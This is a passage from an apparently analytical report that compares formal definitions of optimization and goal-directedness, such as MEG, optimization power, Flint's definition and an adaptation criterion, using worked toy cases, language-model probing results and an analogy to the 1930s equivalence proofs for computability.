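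A lookup table would need to store only the next move, so evidence that the model plans further ahead would help to distinguish it from a lookup table. The probes predicted the next move with 66.5% accuracy from the model's activity after it had reasoned, and 41.5% from its activity before. For the next five moves together, the probes did better using the activity before reasoning, getting all five right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would achieve this 0.1% of the time, but a probe that knew only that the goal was below and to the right could guess between two moves each time and succeed about 3% of the time (own working). The evidence for plans several moves long is therefore weaker than the comparison with random guessing suggests.

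Changing the model's internal activity is a stronger test than reading it. The researchers replaced parts of that activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they did this in all layers at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had worked did not change its moves. The probes showed that the model contained the information, but not that it used it there.

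### Several definitions on one model

No study appears to have run two or more of the five definitions on the same language model. Arghal and colleagues discuss MEG but do not calculate it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* compares its own measure with two others, the number of measurements a model takes and the model's willingness to rebuild a tower, but neither is one of the five.

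The grids would make such a comparison fairly easy. An experimenter could record the model's ordinary moves, calculate optimization power and MEG for reaching the goal, and run the device-or-agent test on the same record. The experimenter could also test for robust convergence by moving the agent to another square. This would be an easy test for a model that sees the whole grid afresh at every step, since each new position is another starting point.

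To test adaptation, the experimenter could swap the effects of the commands "left" and "right" for a series of runs without telling the model. The prompt would have to include earlier moves and their results for the model to discover the change. A model that learned to send the opposite command would reach the goal again, even with frozen parameters. One that kept sending the old commands would move the agent away from any goal to its left or right, however well the model had scored before the swap.

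## Why the verdicts differ and what agreement would show

If someone swapped a language model's "left" and "right" commands and ran all five definitions on the results, the verdicts would probably differ, as they did for most of the earlier cases. But two verdicts conflict only if they concern the same thing. To check this, one can give every definition the same inputs and compute the verdicts again:

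1. Name one system, and say how much of its history belongs to it.
2. Fix one target, one set of variables and one list of options.
3. Fix one baseline.
4. Use one record of behaviour, including the results of any lasting changes to the surroundings.

Many disagreements don't survive this.

### Disagreements that disappear

Some verdicts on the liver concern the organ, and others concern the whole person. The liver scored 10 bits of optimization power for its owner's income, while the adaptation criterion excluded it and Flint's definition yielded no verdict. The 10 bits compare the same person with and without a liver. The heart and the lungs would each score 10 bits too, for an income worth 10 bits in total (own working), so the score measures only how much the income depends on an organ, not the organ's share of the work. The definitions agree if the system is the whole person in an economy,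 because a high income is improbable by default, and the person recovers from setbacks and would change jobs if wages changed.

Filan thinks a liver is an optimizer, since it reliably keeps the body's chemistry steady. He objects only to calling income its target.

Flint's definition still has no way to identify which part of a system is responsible for the optimization. Kenton and colleagues doubted that retargetability could supply one, because changing almost any variable changes the outcome. A damaged liver, for example, affects someone's income as surely as a new career plan does. This is a gap in what the definition covers, but it doesn't contradict anyone's verdict.

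The verdicts on the thermostat depend partly on whether the system includes its designers, but agreeing on that boundary isn't enough to make them match. Without its designers, the thermostat still belongs to an optimizing system by Flint's definition and still fails the adaptation criterion. This remaining difference comes from the disturbances used. The verdict under Flint's definition was based on open windows, whereas Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater that starts to cool the room. If the altered heater counts as a disturbance, the house never gets back to 20 °C, and both verdicts are no. If the designers live in the house and rewire the thermostat, both are yes (own working).

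The verdicts also depend on when the change happens. In the published example, the designers learn about the heater before they build anything. If they had instead built the thermostat years ago and since died, the thermostat and its creation process would still pass the adaptation criterion, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater, but the house would freeze. To make the verdicts agree, one has to start Flint's system before the design stage as well. Someone who only wants to know whether an installed thermostat will cope with the change should start both tests from the present.

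The verdicts on the billiard table depend heavily on the baseline. One exact final arrangement scored 150 bits and "all balls at rest" scored zero, but Flint's definition excluded the exact arrangement and included "all balls at rest".

Coming to rest scored zero because the default was the table behaving as usual. Flint's definition compares against all the states in which the balls might start. With that default, coming to rest scores 150 bits if each of the 15 balls has 1,024 equally likely velocities, one of them zero. The exact arrangement scored 150 bits in a single run, but Flint's definition concerns what happens across many disturbed runs. If someone names the arrangement in advance and the balls stop somewhere random each time, the average score is 150 × 2⁻¹⁵⁰ bits, which is practically zero. The definitions therefore agree on both targets when they use the same default and the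 same runs (own working).

The choice of variables can still change the shared verdict. When a reader proposed "at rest" as the target, Flint accepted that the table then qualifies, just as a ball rolling downhill does. Another reader pointed out that the energy of the moving balls becomes heat, and that there are vastly more ways to spread this energy among the molecules of the balls and table than to keep the balls moving. If one counts every molecule, the target contains nearly all possible states, as maximum disorder does for the universe.

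The same reader applied this to the ball in the valley, and seems to be right. Flint requires the configuration space to cover the complete physical system, and by that standard his own example is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. It looks stronger only if one describes it by the ball's position and speed alone.

### Disagreements that remain

The verdicts on the rock in the pipe differ because some definitions use only what happened, while the adaptation criterion uses what would happen after a change. This case seems to belong with those above, since one can include the changes when applying the other definitions too. Suppose the pipe comes in several equally common widths, each blocked by a different one of 1,024 possible rock sizes, and the rock is always the same size.

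| Number of widths | Rock's optimization power (bits) | Rock's MEG (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 0 |

All figures are this report's own calculations. An inflatable plug that adjusts to the width would score 10 bits in every row. With enough widths in the record, all three definitions distinguish the plug from the rock, so they no longer disagree on that point.

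Suppose two plugs each measure the pipe and inflate to the right size. Then someone opens a bypass, so that water gets through whatever the plugs do. One plug still inflates to match the width of the pipe, and the other stays at its smallest size because inflating would make no difference.

No choice of shared inputs makes the definitions agree on the two plugs. The procedure of Kenton and colleagues rejects the plug that keeps matching the width, as it rejects a reflex, and accepts the other plug. MEG gives both plugs the same score however many trials with a bypass the record includes, because no plug size stops the water in those trials and so neither plug gains anything. Optimization power is also the same for both, because the water gets past both (own working).

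The two plugs stop water equally well, but Kenton and colleagues would say that only a system that adapts can be *trying* to influence something in a systematic way. The other two measures don't capture that difference.

Disagreements between yes-or-no verdicts and degrees need a different check, which is whether a single cutoff can put every "yes" above it and every "no" below it. Flint's two verdicts on the universe, that it isn't an optimizing system and that it is an extremely weak one, differ only in where he puts the cutoff. For MEG and the adaptation criterion, there may be no cutoff that works. A mouse that steps toward the cheese by fixed habit scores 1 bit on MEG but doesn't adapt. A mouse that learns, but steps correctly only 80% of the time, adapts but scores 0.28 bits. Any cutoff that includes the second mouse also includes the first (own working), so replacing the yes-or-no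 criterion with a degree would not settle the disagreement.

### Do the definitions capture different properties?

Neuropsychologists conclude that recognising faces and recognising objects are separate abilities partly because some patients lose only one and some lose only the other. A similar argument suggests that the properties on the list are separate. The habitual mouse has a high MEG but doesn't adapt. The mouse that can't smell and goes left would go right if the cheese were usually there. It adapts, but its MEG is zero. A mouse that moves randomly and stops when it finds cheese converges on it robustly, but nobody could predict its steps from its goal. An exact arrangement of billiard balls can be extremely improbable even if the table has none of the other properties on the list.

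Part of this evidence depends on unequal inputs. After the cheese has moved, the mouse that can't smell scores 1 bit, so one of the separations disappears as the record grows. The plugs are better evidence because their inputs already match.

The researchers write as though they were measuring the same thing. MacDermott and colleagues list the advantages of their approach over that of Kenton and colleagues, which makes sense only if the two approaches have the same purpose. (MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers.) Kenton and colleagues do distinguish their concept from at least one other. They cite a 2020 proposal by Richard Ngo, in which a goal-directed system has self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility, and remark that this is agency in a much stronger sense than they need.

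### Are they imperfect attempts at one property?

*Defining optimization* says that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted, although people tend to feel that they know one when they see it. It also distinguishes a definition from a practical test, since someone could know exactly what optimization is and still be unable to tell whether a given system does it. Some of the five proposals might therefore differ because some are definitions and others are practical tests.

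There are signs that the definitions are converging. Kenton and colleagues found that their criterion fits Garrabrant's 2021 description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past, through the agent's model of the future. In their graphs, arrows run backward in time to the decision rule from the mechanisms of its later consequences. They also consider their definition fully consistent with decision theory, in which an agent chooses by expected consequences. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG after interventions, which would bring it closer to the adaptation criterion.

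It would not bring it all the way, as the plugs show. Someone could still add a condition to MEG that rewards a system for no longer responding once its choices stop mattering. It is hard to say whether that would repair the measure or turn it into a different one, and our intuitive sense of what an optimizer is is too vague to settle the question.

### Is there no observer-independent fact?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by David Abel and colleagues, starts from four conditions for agency, due largely to Xabier Barandiaran and co-authors. A system needs a boundary, must be the source of its own actions, must have a goal, and must adapt its behaviour in pursuit of it. The argument is that each condition depends on a choice:

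- *Boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr described a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. In a learning program, the boundary can enclose a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the optimal policy depends on which.
- *Source of action.* A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over isn't the source of its fall. A causal test for this depends on which variables the model contains.
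- *Goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can have the goal of doing so, and a rock can have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour at all. Excluding such goals takes a further principle, such as simplicity, maximum entropy or Dennett's usefulness.
- *Adaptation.* A policy that assigns an action to each input changes its output when the input changes, but always does the same thing with the same input. One can call it adaptive or fixed.

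Abel and colleagues conclude that a system has agency only relative to a *reference frame*, their name for the four choices together. They describe the argument as purely philosophical. They don't define frames formally or prove the claim, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

The argument about boundaries is the easiest to answer, because a person and a person with a stick are two systems, and each could have its own correct verdict. Abel and colleagues anticipate this answer and reply that their case doesn't depend on boundaries alone.

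The argument about goals proves less than it seems to. A reward of zero is consistent with every behaviour because it predicts none, and every system's MEG for it is zero. The choice of variables is also constrained. Kenton and colleagues require that each variable be measurable and changeable, that its values cover all the possibilities without overlapping, and that no value of one variable logically rule out a value of another. Many models satisfy these rules, but calling the choice among them "arbitrary" is too strong.

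The argument about adaptation is stronger, because whether a policy with a memory adapts does depend on how long a trial lasts, and the definition doesn't specify the length.

Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion, starting from Dennett. If an observer may attribute a goal whenever doing so helps to predict a system, several attributions may work equally well in different contexts. They argue that anyone who accepts this has given up objective measurement, and that a researcher who then treats a score as a measure of a real goal has brought back the inner cause that Dennett's approach did without. They add that if we probe for intentional behaviour, we will find some.

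They also doubt that a goal is always inside the system. A mouse may learn to search for cheese while aware only of something yellow, and an astronaut may set off for the Evening Star without knowing it is Venus. They cite a study of mice that found brain activity tracking an animal's progress through a task, and conclude that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

These arguments make a stronger case against treating a score as a measurement of some inner object than against measuring at all, since people who agree on a frame will get the same score. A search for goals can also fail. In CliffWorld, no utility function that the algorithm tried predicted a nearly random policy well. Someone could test the mouse's goal by putting down a piece of yellow plastic and seeing where the mouse goes. No such experiment would show whether the spacecraft's goal is the Evening Star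 or Venus, but no prediction about the spacecraft depends on the difference.

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating the measures as useful heuristics if people state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They would rather simulate many agents in a realistic environment and watch for features such as persistence. That avoids referring to mental states, but someone still has to choose a target by saying what the agent is persisting in. Rajcic and Søgaard also note that people may in future use AI agents quite differently from the way the simulation assumes.

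Frame-dependence can't explain every disagreement. The verdicts on the two plugs differ even when the boundary, variables, target and record are the same, so the disagreement must come from the definitions. This favours the view that the definitions capture different properties, at least for MEG and the adaptation criterion. Abel and colleagues could accept this, because several distinct properties can each depend on a frame.

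### The precedent from computability

In the 1930s, mathematicians wanted to define exactly which functions a person could calculate by following rules. Alonzo Church proposed the *lambda-definable* functions, which can be written in a notation where every calculation is a substitution. Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, defined the *general recursive* functions, whose values follow from a set of equations by simple steps. Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of instructions.

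The three definitions look very different, but they pick out the same functions. Church and Stephen Kleene proved this for the first two in 1936, and Turing proved it for his machines soon afterwards. The proofs show how to translate from one definition to another. For example, one can code any Turing machine's tape as a number and write equations that take the number for one step to the number for the next. The definitions therefore agree on every function on the whole numbers, including those nobody has thought of.

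Agreement on examples is much weaker evidence. The *primitive recursive* functions, for example, are those a program can calculate using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. They include addition, multiplication, powers and the test for prime numbers. Comparing them with the general recursive functions on ordinary arithmetic would have shown perfect agreement. But in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann published a function that a person can calculate by rules and that grows faster than any primitive recursive function. In a later, simpler version, its value is 61 for the inputs 3 and 3, and has 19,729 digits for the inputs 4 and 2.

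Similarly, optimization power minus the default's score and MEG with the optional minus sign rank all five mice in the same order. They would do so for any success rate when there are two outcomes that are equally likely by default, so testing more such mice would not have revealed that the measures can disagree. They do disagree in the earlier example with outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle outcome for certain scores −0.14 bits on the first measure and 0.12 on the second, while an even gamble on the best and worst outcomes scores 0.07 and −0.03 (own working).

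Computability depends on something like a frame too, because a calculation works on numerals, and someone has to decide which number each numeral stands for. Suppose someone numbered all computer programs so that those that eventually stop got even numerals and the rest got odd ones. Anyone could then tell whether a program stops by looking at its last digit, even though Turing proved that no general method exists. Mathematicians exclude this by requiring a notation in which one can count. Dependence on a frame stopped being a problem for computability once there was a rule for which frames are acceptable. Abel and colleagues say that agency lacks such a rule.

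### What the theorem would be here

A corresponding theorem for MEG and the adaptation criterion might be that, for every causal model in some broad class, the procedure finds a decision aimed at a utility if and only if the decision's MEG for that utility is above some cutoff across a stated range of lasting changes. The two plugs are a counterexample to this version, since they have the same MEG but only one passes.

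Half of the theorem may hold for a narrower class of systems. If a system follows the single best policy after every lasting change, and that policy isn't always the same, its rule must respond to the changes. Kenton and colleagues also assume that agents never switch between equally good rules without a reason, which then excludes the plug that keeps matching the width (own working). But that assumption describes rational agents, so the theorem would hold only among systems that someone had already accepted as agents.

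The results that do exist connect smaller pieces.

| Link | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MEG and soft-optimal policies (MacDermott and colleagues) | In an MDP, exactly one policy is the most random for each attainable expected utility, and it has the form π_β | Problems where the system can't see the whole state, such as the corridor mouse that knows only a direction; the other four definitions |
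| Utility and description length (Wentworth) | Maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the expected length of a description of the world | A unit of utility that isn't arbitrary; any test of whether a system does either |
| Optimization power and convergence (own working) | If all states in a basin are equally likely by default, a system that reaches the target in a share *r* of runs averages *r* × log₂(basin size ÷ target size) bits, counting failures as ties | How to choose the basin and target; disturbances that never stop |
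| Mechanisms and decisions (Kenton and colleagues) | One can translate a graph of mechanisms into a graph of decisions and utilities and back again | Graphs in which some mechanism responds to others without being a decision rule; whether adaptation is the right test |

The first link is the most solid, but it connects MEG to a standard model of imperfect choice, which isn't one of the five definitions. Only the third link connects two of them.

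Even a full equivalence might not be enough. McGregor and colleagues give an equivalence between behaving deterministically and being the only optimal policy for some goal, but the lectern meets both conditions. The equivalence also fails for systems with limited memory. Suppose a driver must take the second exit from a motorway, but the exits look identical and he can't remember whether he has passed one. Always exiting and never exiting both fail, while tossing a fair coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best he can do (own working). This random policy is the only optimal one available to him.

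The equivalence proofs of the 1930s didn't show that the formally defined functions were the ones people had in mind as computable, either. Gödel had found Church's proposal unsatisfactory. Turing's analysis persuaded him by considering a person calculating with pencil and paper, who can take in only a few symbols at a time and be in only finitely many states of mind.
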